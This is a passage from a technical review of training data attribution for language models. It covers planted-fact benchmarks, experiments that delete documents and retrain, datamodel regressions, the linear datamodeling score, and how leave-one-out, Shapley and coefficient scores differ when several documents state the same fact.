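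In six further runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues planted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model did not remember them. Its checkpoints showed that it had learned some of the texts and then lost them over the following 36,000 updates. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the finished model remembered more than one trained with the copies spread evenly.

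Removing the same planted documents can have a large effect or almost none, depending on when they appear in training. Experimenters can tell which is the case by testing the finished model's recall, but not from their records of what they planted.

### How the benchmarks define the right documents

The planted documents are known in all of these projects, but the projects differ in how they connect those documents to what the model learned. Hubble's planting records could serve as ground truth for attribution in the same way, although Hubble is not an attribution benchmark.

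| Project | Documents that count as right | Evidence that planting changed the model | Status of the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTRACE-SYNTH | Every example that states the invented fact | Recall rose from 0 to 81 percent | Causal per group, assumed per document |
| Hubble | Every copy of the planted text | Comparison with a matched model and with texts held back at random | Causal per group, with an average effect for each number of copies |
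| FakeWiki | The source article and rewrites that keep its facts | Not part of the key's definition | Assumed from construction |
| CATT | Every document that teaches the invented fact | Accuracy on new questions | Causal per group, and per document only if one document teaches the fact |
| *DATE-LM* | Training examples with the altered answer | Altered answers rose from 1.9 to 43.6 percent in the largest model | Causal per group, assumed per document |

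#### FakeWiki

Li and colleagues (May 2026) continued pretraining nine models on the FakeWiki articles for three passes, then asked five short questions about each article. An attribution method succeeds if its top ten results include the source article, a paraphrase of it, or a new article written around the same answers. Anti-documents, which cover the same topic but lack the facts needed to answer the question, count as wrong.

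This key is fixed before training, so it would be the same whether a model learned an article, ignored it or guessed the answer. Li and colleagues say that methods for estimating influence address "a complementary causal question". Their own aim is to give an auditor a short list of documents that support a response, and the key is reasonable for that purpose.

Showing that the articles caused the model's answers would require evidence that a model trained without them answers differently. It would also require evidence about the effect of the anti-documents, which repeat the subject's name and much of the original wording. Training on them could strengthen or weaken the answer even though they do not state it. Li and colleagues' best method ranked a correct document in its top ten for 52.2 percent of responses, compared with 37.3 percent for the strongest text-search method. These figures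 measure how well each method finds supporting text, and they would be the same even if removing that text had no effect on the model.

#### CATT

Yu and colleagues checked that their models had learned the facts and reported accuracy for each number of documents. Because the facts are arbitrary and new, the models' accuracy is good evidence that each group of documents taught its fact. The key then gives every document in the group equal credit.

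Measured against this key, standard gradient methods did worse as more documents taught the same fact. If N documents teach a fact, a method's score is the share of those N that appear in its top N results. As N rose from 1 to 50 for the invented functions, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way the methods combine the words of a document. Usually only a few words carry the fact, and averaging over the whole text drowns them out. The standard training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

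gradient of standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

By the end of training, the model may assign the crucial word in a document a probability of 0.99. The factor 1 − p is then 0.01, so that word barely affects the score. Yu and colleagues replaced the standard loss with negative log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, these changes raised the score of the simplest gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00.

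A perfect score means that the method ranks every document about a function above every other document. It does not mean that the documents about the function contributed equally, or that the others contributed nothing. Some of the CATT corpora contain distractors, one-line texts that copy the wording of a test question and give the same answer, but for a different function. These distractors seem to affect recall. With ten documents per function, accuracy was 100 percent without distractors and averaged 77.5 percent with them. The comparison is rough, because adding distractors also doubled the number of updates and the results varied widely between seeds. If the distractors did cause the drop, they influenced the model's answers even though the key counts them as wrong documents.

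#### DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* (2025) alters real facts instead of inventing new ones. It uses 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada. For each pair, it substitutes the second entity for the first in half of the training examples whose answer is the first. In one altered example, the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. The training set also includes unaltered examples and 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 examples.

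The test questions are about facts that the training set does not contain. After training, one model answered that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, apparently because it had learned from other examples to replace Italy with Canada. No training example states this answer, so labeling by entailment would yield no source for it, but the altered examples are still a plausible cause.

*DATE-LM* checked that the altered examples had changed the models by comparing each model with what appears to be a version trained without those examples. Llama 3.1 8B gave altered answers 1.9 percent of the time without the examples and 43.6 percent with them, while its correct answers fell from 85.5 to 37.2 percent. The effect was smaller in the two models with about a billion parameters, where altered answers rose from 2.3 to 9.1 percent in one and from 0.8 to 13.6 percent in the other. The attribution test uses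 only questions to which a model gave the altered answer in all five attempts.

This is good evidence that the altered examples, as a group, caused the altered answers. But the model learned a general substitution from many examples, so there is less reason than usual to think each one contributed equally.

### What planted facts may fail to represent

Planting gives researchers control over a fact's sources, but a planted fact may not behave like a natural one. One concern is the planted text's share of the training data. CATT's models were fine-tuned only on planted text and lost much of their other knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the original model scored 49.5 percent, while the three fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 19.7 and 33.9 percent. Attribution results from such a model may not hold for one that keeps its general knowledge.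 Hubble largely avoids this problem because planted text is only a small part of its corpus. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the perturbed models.

Natural facts are also connected to other text in the training data. FTRACE-SYNTH excludes inference from related facts by design, so it cannot test whether a method finds documents that support a fact indirectly. The nationality guesses in Hubble show that background associations can supply part of an answer even when the person is fictional.

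Related text might also make a document easier to remember. Wei and colleagues expected the models to remember passages from popular books better than passages from obscure ones, because the web contains more discussion of popular books. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models. This suggests related text matters little for memorising passages, but it may matter more for recalling facts.

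The artificial style of planted documents seems to be a smaller problem. Besides the invented biographies, Wei and colleagues planted the opening sentences of real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which contain details about the applicants. When the training data included 16 copies of a document and the prompt included the text before a detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered details from both kinds of document almost every time. Wei and colleagues could not test the court records with prompts that gave only the person's name, which are closer to how people ask about facts.

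Repetition is harder to judge because exact copies are the easiest documents to plant, but natural sources usually state a fact in different words. Paraphrases improved name-only recall of the biographies, but a model trained on paraphrased questions and answers from MMLU, an earlier test of general knowledge, still failed on the original questions.

Yu and colleagues developed their improvements to attribution methods on invented facts, then tested them on the real facts in FTRACE-TREX. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured the fall in accuracy. When they removed the largest number of TRAK's top documents, accuracy fell by 8 percent with the standard loss and by 40 percent with negative log-odds. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens had often made a large difference on the invented facts, but on the real ones it changed the result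 by at most six percentage points, sometimes for the worse.

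## Removing the labelled documents and retraining

Researchers can't control where a real fact appears in the training data, but they can delete every document that a benchmark labels as a source and retrain the model. If those documents taught the model the fact, recall should drop sharply. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) ran this test on FTRACE-TREX in *TRAK* and found that the retrained models still answered most of the questions correctly.

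### The 2023 experiment on FTRACE-TREX

The main purpose of their work was to introduce TRAK, an attribution method that estimates the effect of removing a document without retraining. TRAK treats the model as if it were a logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model for which a standard formula approximates the effect of leaving out one training example. It computes a gradient for each training example and compresses it to a few thousand numbers by random projection. The score is then

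score(document, query) = φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(document) × (1 − p)

Here φ is a compressed gradient, Φ is the matrix of compressed gradients for all training examples, and p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer in the document. The middle term reduces the weight of gradient directions that many examples share. Yu and colleagues later removed the factor 1 − p by switching to negative log-odds. Park and colleagues averaged the scores over several models.

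On FTRACE-TREX, TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. Judged by the labels, TRAK was therefore much worse at finding sources than BM25, which matches words. The model was mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, about half as many as the version that Akyürek and colleagues used.

To find out whether the method or the labels were at fault, Park and colleagues chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They made three reduced training sets and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on each. The results are averages over the 50 facts and eight models.

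| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34 |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10 |
| All labelled proponents | 10,780 | 12 |

In the last case, the training set no longer contained any example that T-REx links to one of the 50 facts. The models still answered 88 percent of them correctly, though they should have known almost none. Removing the examples TRAK selected lowered accuracy almost three times as much, even though TRAK was poor at finding the labelled proponents. Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's low score was an artifact of the benchmark, because finding text that supports an answer differs from finding the text that caused the model to give it.

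### A repeat with equal removals

TRAK's and BM25's sets were almost the same size, so the number of examples does not explain the difference between TRAK's 34 percent and BM25's 10 percent. The set of labelled proponents was only 60 percent as large as TRAK's, so the 7,000 additional examples in TRAK's set may explain part of the difference between 34 and 12 percent. Each set contained only 0.7 to 1.2 percent of the 1.56 million training examples, so the loss of text probably had little effect by itself.

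The baseline is a more serious problem. Park and colleagues measured each fall in accuracy from 100 percent, because they had chosen 50 questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly. A new model fine-tuned on the same data would get some of them wrong by chance. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues measured this shortfall by choosing 50 facts in a similar way and fine-tuning eight new models on the full training set. The new models answered between 80 and 92 percent of the questions correctly, with an average of 86 percent.

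A new seed alone can therefore cause a drop of about 14 points. If the seed had a similar effect on the models of Park and colleagues, removal might not have caused the falls of 12 and 10 percent, and the effect of removing the examples TRAK selected would be closer to 20 points than to 34.

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better baseline and the same number of removals each time. They removed 11,522 examples, which is the number of labelled proponents for their 50 facts. For each attribution method, they cycled through the facts, taking the next document in each fact's ranking until they reached this number. They compared every retrained model with one trained on the full training set with the same seed. All the models trained for 60,000 steps, so the deletions did not shorten training.

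| Examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts (points) | Share of each fact's proponents removed (%) | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled proponents | 9 ± 3 | 100 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 15 ± 5 | 76 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 8 ± 2 | 13 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, without the factor 1 − p | 40 ± 4 | 24 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 ± 2 | 17 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, with negative log-odds | 44 ± 2 | 27 | 15.3 |

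The margins are one standard error. The results for BM25 and the labelled proponents come from three seeds, and the others come from eight. EK-FAC, like TRAK, is a gradient method that gives less weight to directions that many examples share.

Yu and colleagues again found that removing the labelled proponents had a weak effect, this time against a proper control. They did not reproduce TRAK's large effect, since removing the examples selected by its published form did no more damage than removing the labelled ones. They computed the TRAK scores from one model, whereas Park and colleagues had used ten, and they also removed fewer examples and used a stricter baseline. Any of these changes could have reduced TRAK's effect, and the experiment does not separate them. TRAK's effect was large again without the factor 1 − p, while EK-FAC's was large with or without it.

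The result about the labels is therefore better supported than the result about TRAK. The most damaging sets contained only about a quarter of the labelled proponents, so most of the examples that mattered for these models' performance had no label.

### Where the answers came from

Both groups removed all the labelled proponents at once, so overdetermination among them can't explain these results. The pretrained model got all 50 of Yu and colleagues' facts wrong, but fine-tuning without any labelled proponents still raised its accuracy on them to about 77 percent. The model must have got its answers from unlabelled examples, pretraining, or both.

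Errors in the labels are the simplest explanation, since any statement of a fact that T-REx missed stayed in the training set. Park and colleagues accepted that the labels may contain errors but doubted that these could explain such a large difference. The BM25 results support their view. BM25 matches words, so it should find most of the unlabelled sentences that name both the subject and the object. In the repeat experiment, the BM25 set combined 76 percent of each fact's proponents with other examples that share words with the query. Removing this set lowered accuracy by 15 points, which is not clearly different from 9 given the margins of error. If missed statements were the main source of the answers, accuracy should have fallen much further. The check is incomplete because about a quarter of the proponents remained and BM25 can miss a sentence that refers to its subject only by a pronoun.

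A model might also infer the answer from other facts, as with the sentence about Obama and Honolulu. In Park and colleagues' example, a model works out which country has the largest pyramid by combining a sentence that places the pyramid in Giza with one that places Giza in Egypt. To test this, researchers would also have to remove the intermediate facts, for example by deleting every sentence about the pyramid or about Giza. Neither group did this on FTRACE-TREX.

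The evidence better supports a third possibility, that models learn patterns of wording. Park and colleagues suggested that a model could learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence that says a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. If so, removing such sentences should also make the model worse at answering similar questions about other people. Yu and colleagues checked 5,797 other facts that shared a relation with one of the 50. Removing the examples selected by the modified TRAK lowered accuracy on these facts by 11.7 points, while removing the labelled proponents lowered it by 1.1. On 2,590 facts with different relations, no removal changed accuracy by more than 4 points. The gradient methods had evidently selected some examples that teach a model how to answer a certain kind of question.

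Such general patterns explain only part of the drop, since accuracy fell more than three times as far on the 50 targeted facts as on the others. But the remaining 28 points may not all come from removing statements of those facts. For a question about a Korean person, a method may give high ranks to examples of the patterns most useful for Korean names, and removing those examples would lower accuracy most on the targeted facts.

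The last possibility is prior knowledge, which Akyürek and colleagues warned about. Both experiments restarted from the pretrained model, which made them feasible, but the deletions affected only the fine-tuning data. Pretraining on Wikipedia had probably already exposed a model in the "without" condition to many of the removed sentences.

The choice of facts made this more likely. Park and colleagues and Yu and colleagues excluded only queries where the pretrained model ranked the right answer first, a looser filter than the top-three rule of Akyürek and colleagues. A fact therefore counted as new even if its answer ranked second, and fine-tuning on other questions of the same form might have been enough to move it to first. This would also explain why examples of an answer pattern mattered more than statements of the fact, since the model would have needed training in giving the answer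 more than the information itself. The experiments can't distinguish answers the model learned in pretraining from answers it produced by following a pattern. That would require removing the statements from pretraining too.

### Removing co-mentions from a pretraining corpus

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, removed documents from the pretraining data, though with a different model and different questions. The questions came from TriviaQA, and the training text was C4, 305 gigabytes of English web pages.

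Kandpal and colleagues identified the main entity in each question and in its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They then used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to database entries, to find every web document that mentions both. A document gets this co-mention label if the two names appear anywhere in it, even many paragraphs apart.

Kandpal and colleagues sorted the questions into bins by their number of co-mention documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). They sampled 100 questions from each bin and deleted every co-mention document for those questions. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the remaining documents.

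Both models did similarly poorly on questions with few co-mention documents. On questions with many, the model trained on the reduced corpus did much worse than the other. Kandpal and colleagues took this as evidence that the number of relevant documents causally affects accuracy.

The documents in the low bins may have been useful even though removing them made little difference. If the full-corpus model answers 5 percent of the questions in a bin correctly, removal can lower its accuracy by at most 5 points. The results also compare the effects of removing groups of very different sizes. A question in the bin from 10,000 to 100,000 lost at least a thousand times as many documents as one in the bin from 1 to 10.

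A bigger difficulty is that this deletion removed about 30 percent of C4, whereas Speck and Shepard changed only one row of one batch. Both models made a single pass through their data, so the retrained model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledged that this made the retrained model slightly worse overall. To allow for this, they looked only at questions whose documents they had removed, but shorter training can lower accuracy on those questions too.

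The pattern across the bins doesn't separate the two effects either, because a general decline would also show up mainly in the high bins, which hold the questions the first model could answer. Training another model on C4 without a random 30 percent of its documents would have separated them. The comparison also uses only one model per corpus, and with 100 questions in a bin, chance can change the result by several points.

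Other findings by Kandpal and colleagues make a causal effect more plausible. The accuracy of the language model BLOOM-176B rose from 25 percent to more than 55 percent as the number of co-mention documents rose from 10 to 10,000. Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, but on another set of questions, people who could read the background text were most accurate on those with the fewest co-mention documents. Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only one of the two entities. Among questions with fewer than five co-mention documents, these counts were no longer related to accuracy. This suggests that a document must mention both entities to help, although the evidence is correlational and doesn't come from retraining.

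### What the co-mention documents contained

To check their labels, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 questions, picked one co-mention document for each at random, and judged by hand how much information it contained about the answer. They found that 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained some relevant information. A typical document in this second group says that William Van Alen designed the Chrysler Building but not that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, which the question also mentions.

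About 60 percent of the documents were therefore relevant in some way. By comparison, crowd workers accepted at least 88 percent of the matches in T-REx. The lower rate is unsurprising because two names are more likely to appear together by accident on a long web page than in a sentence from an encyclopedia.

The deletion removed many documents that state the answer and about twice as many that don't. If accuracy fell because of the missing documents, the cause could be the third that state the answer, the partly relevant ones, or other information about the same people and places. The check also didn't cover documents that the entity linker missed. If those documents state the answer, the measured effect would be too small.

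### Removing facts from Persian training text

A more recent experiment removed far less text and included the random control. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns a fact in English can recall it in Persian. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English text and code and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They removed sentences about 500 facts from the Persian text, such as the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton.

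To test recall, they put five possible answers into Persian sentences and counted the one with the highest probability as the model's choice. They chose four plausible wrong answers, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian person's birthplace. Blind guessing would give 20 percent, but the English model, which had never trained on Persian, scored 26 percent.

| Persian training text | Share of text removed (%) | Accuracy in Persian (%) |
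| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 26.0 |
| Full corpus | 0 | 46.6 |
| Without random sentences | 7.79 | 47.2 |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 0.61 | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50 | 32.4 |

The random control deleted only sentences that mention none of the subjects or objects. It removed almost as much text as deleting all subject sentences, but accuracy did not fall, differing from the full corpus by 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500. The falls in the last two rows must therefore come from what the deleted sentences contained. The control does not support the same conclusion about Kandpal and colleagues' result, because they removed about four times as large a share of their corpus.

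Training on the full Persian corpus raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing the sentences with co-mention labels eliminated 6.6 points of this gain, or about a third. Removing every sentence that names the subject eliminated 14.2 points, or more than two thirds. Sentences without a co-mention label therefore seem to have supplied much of the gain.

Oji and colleagues think that the model learned the facts from neighbouring sentences. One sentence may name Einstein and the next may say that he died in Princeton, so neither contains both names. The T-REx article on Andorra has the same structure. Removing sentences that name Einstein also breaks this connection, because the sentence about Princeton no longer shows who died there.

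The larger deletion might also have lowered accuracy because the model never saw the subject's name in Persian. Oji and colleagues tested this by replacing the subject sentences with neutral ones that contain the name but give no relevant facts. Accuracy was even lower, at 28.0 percent, so an unfamiliar name does not seem to be the main cause. This is not conclusive, because accuracy was slightly higher with replacement than with deletion when the researchers phrased the tests as questions and answers.

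The experiment also shows that a model can answer some questions correctly without having seen the fact stated. When Oji and colleagues replaced the plausible wrong answers with random ones, the score of the model trained without any subject sentences rose from 32.4 to 42.4 percent. A model can use a Persian name to rule out most foreign cities, for example. Some apparent recall on an easy test is therefore the kind of guesswork that Park and colleagues suspected, and removing the sources of a fact will not eliminate it.

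Deletion affected some kinds of facts much more than others. Removing the subject sentences lowered accuracy from 96 to 48 percent on questions about which country a city is the capital of. It made no difference for places of death, because the model trained on the full corpus was already close to the level of the English model. A removal effect of zero can mean either that a fact has other sources or that the model never learned it.

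### Why the studies seem to disagree

Park and colleagues' results suggest that labelled documents hardly matter, while Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that they matter a great deal. The two studies use similar labels but different reference corpora. Kandpal and colleagues removed co-mention documents from all of their model's training text, so the model lost most of its access to the fact. Park and colleagues removed labelled sentences from the last stage of training, after the model had already been trained on Wikipedia, so it lost one additional opportunity to learn the fact.

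The two studies also removed different units of text. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted a page that mentions Dante and Florence, they also deleted everything else on it, which might include facts from which a model could infer Dante's birthplace and sentences that show how texts usually describe birthplaces. In FTRACE-TREX, each training example is a single sentence, so removing one left the unlabelled sentences around it in the training set. Deleting whole pages therefore removed much of the material that could have compensated for the missing statements, but it also makes it harder to tell which part of that material mattered.

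Oji and colleagues' experiment lies between the two. They removed sentences from the continued pretraining of a model that had seen the facts in English but not in Persian. Removing the labelled sentences, which name both subject and object, clearly lowered accuracy, but removing all the sentences about the subject lowered it more. The larger deletion includes the smaller one, so the results don't show how far accuracy would fall if only the other sentences about the subject were removed.

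## Scores from many retrainings on random subsets

In the removal experiments described so far, researchers chose a set of documents and retrained without it. This measures the effect of the whole set but not how much each document contributed, and testing another set requires another retraining. Ilyas and colleagues instead retrained hundreds of thousands of times, removing training examples at random each time, and used regression to estimate each example's contribution. They call the fitted function a datamodel.

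### Building a datamodel

A datamodel predicts one output of a trained model from a list of the documents in its training set. It uses only which documents were present, not their text. For fact recall, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the corpus, each containing the same fraction a of the documents. This is the sampling fraction.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset.
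3. Measure how well each model recalls the fact.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts recall from which documents were present.

The linear function is

predicted recall = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

where zⱼ is 1 if document j was in the subset and 0 if it was not. The coefficients θ minimise

average of (predicted recall − measured recall)² + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|)

The second term is a sparsity penalty. It pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero, on the assumption that most documents have nothing to do with the fact. Researchers choose its strength, λ, by checking predictions on subsets held out of the fit. Ilyas and colleagues found that a datamodel fitted to 300,000 trained models without the penalty made worse predictions on new subsets than one fitted to 10,000 models with the best penalty.

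The first two steps don't depend on the fact, so the same trained models can be used for every fact, and only the regression has to be repeated.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each in 17 seconds, on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images. For new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 classifiers.

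Predicting the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 specially chosen images from the full training set was a harder test, because the datamodels had been fitted only to random halves of it. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was still 0.96. The datamodels were also used to find the training images on which each prediction depended. For a fifth of the test images, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 training images would make classifiers give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues retrained without the chosen images for 300 test images, and the classifiers got more than 90 percent of them wrong.

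### What a coefficient measures

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that, with no penalty and unlimited runs, a document's regression coefficient is the average change in recall from adding it to a random subset. Each other document is in the subset with probability a, so the coefficient averages the effect of removing the document over many reference corpora.

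In the earlier example of documents A, B and C, recall was 0.80 with all three, 0.78 with two, 0.65 with A alone and 0.10 with none. Suppose that B or C alone would also give 0.65. Adding A then raises recall by 0.55 if neither of the others is present, by 0.13 if one is, and by 0.02 if both are. In random halves, these cases occur about a quarter, a half and a quarter of the time, so A's coefficient is

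0.55/4 + 0.13/2 + 0.02/4 ≈ 0.21

Its leave-one-out effect is only 0.02. The three coefficients sum to 0.62, fairly close to the group effect of 0.70.

For random halves, the penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by 2λ and sets any coefficient smaller than 2λ in magnitude to zero. A zero in a fitted datamodel can therefore mean that a document had a small effect rather than none.

Subtracting the average recall of the models trained without the document from the average recall of those trained with it is simpler and gives nearly the same result. Ilyas and colleagues proved that when the subsets are random halves of the data and the regression has no penalty, its coefficients converge to this difference, apart from a constant factor. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the calculation to language models, but measured how well they predicted the document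 itself rather than a fact. Its experiments used 400 models, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). The highest-scoring documents were mostly unconventional texts, such as tables, lists and text in capitals. For fact attribution, researchers would keep the same models and measure recall of the fact instead.

Subsets of equal size also provide a random control. Every run trains on about the same amount of text, so a model trained without a given document is trained on other, randomly chosen ones instead.

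### Including planted documents at random

A web corpus has far too many documents to estimate a separate coefficient for each one. With planted facts, researchers can keep the ordinary text fixed and randomise only the planted documents, for example by tossing a coin before each run to decide whether to include each one. The regression then needs only one coefficient per planted document.

Suppose there are 200 planted documents and 100 runs. Each document is present in about 50 runs and absent from about 50. If recall of its fact varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

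0.2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.04

An effect of 0.25 would be clear, but one of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from the noise. The same 100 runs give an estimate for all 200 documents, whereas leave-one-out would need separate runs for each.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, ran an experiment of this kind with Qwen2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Their texts contained five associations, each pairing a sport with a kind of music. For each association, four documents covered the sport and another four covered the music. Each of these ten groups could be included in a run or left out, while 80 background documents were always included. They fine-tuned the model 96 times, on 88 different combinations of groups plus some repeats. A linear datamodel explained 58 percent of the variance in results on combinations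 not used to fit it.

Treating groups as units reduces the number of coefficients further, but it doesn't separate the effects of documents within a group. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effects of both whole sources, such as websites, and the individual documents inside them. It also shows that if only k of N documents matter, the sparsity penalty makes the number of runs required grow with k log N rather than with N. This helps most for facts that the model learns from a few documents.

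### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues turned the same kind of retraining into a test for attribution methods. If a method's scores are right, they should predict what happens when the training set changes. To get a prediction for a subset, the test adds up the scores of the documents in it:

prediction(S′) = sum of the attribution scores of the documents in S′

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the outputs of models trained on the subsets. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so the predictions and outputs can be on different scales. Suppose four subsets give recall of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and a method predicts 1, 3, 2 and 7. Only the middle two are in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.8.

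The standard protocol is as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set.
2. Train five models on each subset, 500 in all.
3. For each query, average the outputs of the five models trained on the same subset.
4. Rank the 100 subsets by average output and by the method's prediction, and compute the Spearman correlation.
5. Average the correlations over all queries. Park and colleagues used 2,000.

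Averaging five models reduces the differences that come from the seed. Some noise remains, so even perfect scores would not reach a correlation of 1.

A datamodel's coefficients are attribution scores, while the LDS is used to evaluate scores from any method. That includes a datamodel's scores, as long as the test uses new subsets. A datamodel tends to do well because it was fitted to predict these outcomes, and Park and colleagues describe it as an "oracle" that often takes too much compute to use. Fitting one can take tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models, whereas 100 to 500 are enough for the LDS.

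A method with a good LDS ranks random halves of the corpus correctly when its scores are added together, but it may still get the effect of a single document wrong. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine attribution methods on the LDS and on predicting leave-one-out effects. For neural networks, six of the nine beat chance on the LDS, but none did noticeably better than chance at predicting leave-one-out effects. For a simple linear classifier, all nine beat chance on both. Noise may partly explain the failure on neural networks, because removing one example changes so little that the measured effects are unreliable.

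The LDS also does not reflect errors in the size of an effect. If a method's scores are all ten times too large, its LDS stays the same because the rankings do not change. A developer who wants to know whether removing some documents would lower recall by 2 points or by 20 needs a different measure, such as the squared error of the predicted change.

### A fact stated in k documents

The differences between the scores are clearest when a fact is overdetermined. Suppose that k documents state a fact, and that a model recalls it perfectly if at least one of them is in the training set and never recalls it otherwise.

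Leave-one-out gives each document an effect of 0 if k is greater than 1, because the model still learns the fact from the others. Leave-group-out gives the k documents together an effect of 1.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. If documents are added to an empty corpus one at a time in random order, a document's Shapley value is the average change in recall when it is added. Here only the first of the k documents to be added changes recall, and each is equally likely to be first, so each has a value of 1/k.

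The datamodel coefficient depends on the sampling fraction a. Adding a document to a random subset changes recall only if the subset contains none of the other k − 1. Each of those is absent with probability 1 − a, so the coefficient is

(1 − a)^(k − 1)

| Documents that state the fact | Leave-one-out | Leave-group-out | Shapley value | Coefficient at a = 0.1 | Coefficient at a = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
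| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.002 |

When ten documents state the fact and the subsets are random halves (a = 0.5), a penalty of λ = 0.001 would set all ten coefficients to zero, so the datamodel would show no source for the fact. Even without a penalty, the coefficients sum to only 0.02, although removing all ten documents destroys recall. At a = 0.1 they sum to 3.9, although recall can fall by at most 1. The best linear function at a = 0.5 explains 43 percent of the variance in recall when three documents state the fact, but only 1 percent when ten do.

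Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar pattern with images. For one test image, they found a group of near-duplicates using a datamodel fitted to random 10% subsets of the training set, but not using one fitted to random 50% subsets. With half the images present, some of the near-duplicates almost always remained, so leaving out any one made little difference.

These numbers differ because they answer different questions:

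- Leave-one-out predicts what happens if a publisher withdraws one document and everything else stays.
- Leave-group-out shows whether the model would know the fact if no document stated it.
- The Shapley value divides the group's effect into shares that add up to the whole, which is useful for paying the suppliers of data.
- The coefficient shows how much a document adds, on average, to a corpus in which a fraction a of the other documents is present.

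Heidari and colleagues show that several of these scores come from one curve, which plots the average effect of adding the document against t, the probability that each other document is present. In this example the curve is (1 − t)^(k − 1), which falls from 1 to 0. Its value at t = 1 is the leave-one-out effect, its value at t = a is the coefficient, and the area under it is the Shapley value. Choosing one of these as the document's contribution means choosing which other documents to assume are in the corpus.

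The Shapley value is never zero for a document that sometimes matters, and the shares always add up, but they depend on how many copies of each document exist. If two publishers each have one page that states the fact, each gets a share of one half. If one of them posts eight more copies of its page, its total share rises to nine tenths, although the model learns nothing new from the copies.

Neither the Shapley value nor the coefficient for random halves shows whether documents are substitutes or complements. Suppose a model learns a rule only if three documents are all present, much as the sorting rules in CATT seemed to require many examples. Each document then makes a difference only if the other two are present, so its coefficient is a², which is 0.25 at a = 0.5, and its Shapley value is 1/3. Both values would be the same for a fact that any one of the three documents could teach. But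 the leave-one-out effect is 1 if all three documents are necessary and 0 if any one is sufficient.

### Datamodels with interactions

A linear datamodel gives each document a fixed contribution, whatever else is in the corpus. Researchers can relax this by adding a term for each pair of documents, each triple and so on, but the number of terms grows quickly. For ten interchangeable documents, the exact formula written this way has 1,023 terms.

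In October 2026, Heidari and colleagues proposed a more compact form, which they call a tensor network datamodel. One version adds up R products, each with one simple factor per document or group:

prediction = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ)

This form can represent redundancy cheaply. Recall of a fact that any of k documents can teach is

1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) … (1 − zₖ)

This is a constant and one product, so R = 2 is enough however many documents there are.

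To test the idea, Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on chains of additions. Solving a chain required two particular relations, each taught by three interchangeable groups of examples. There were 24 groups, and the datamodels learned from 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible combinations. On new combinations, the linear datamodel's squared error was 67 percent of the variance in the results, compared with 7 percent for the best tensor network datamodel. That tensor network datamodel also predicted the effect of removing all three groups that taught a relation about twice as accurately as the linear one.

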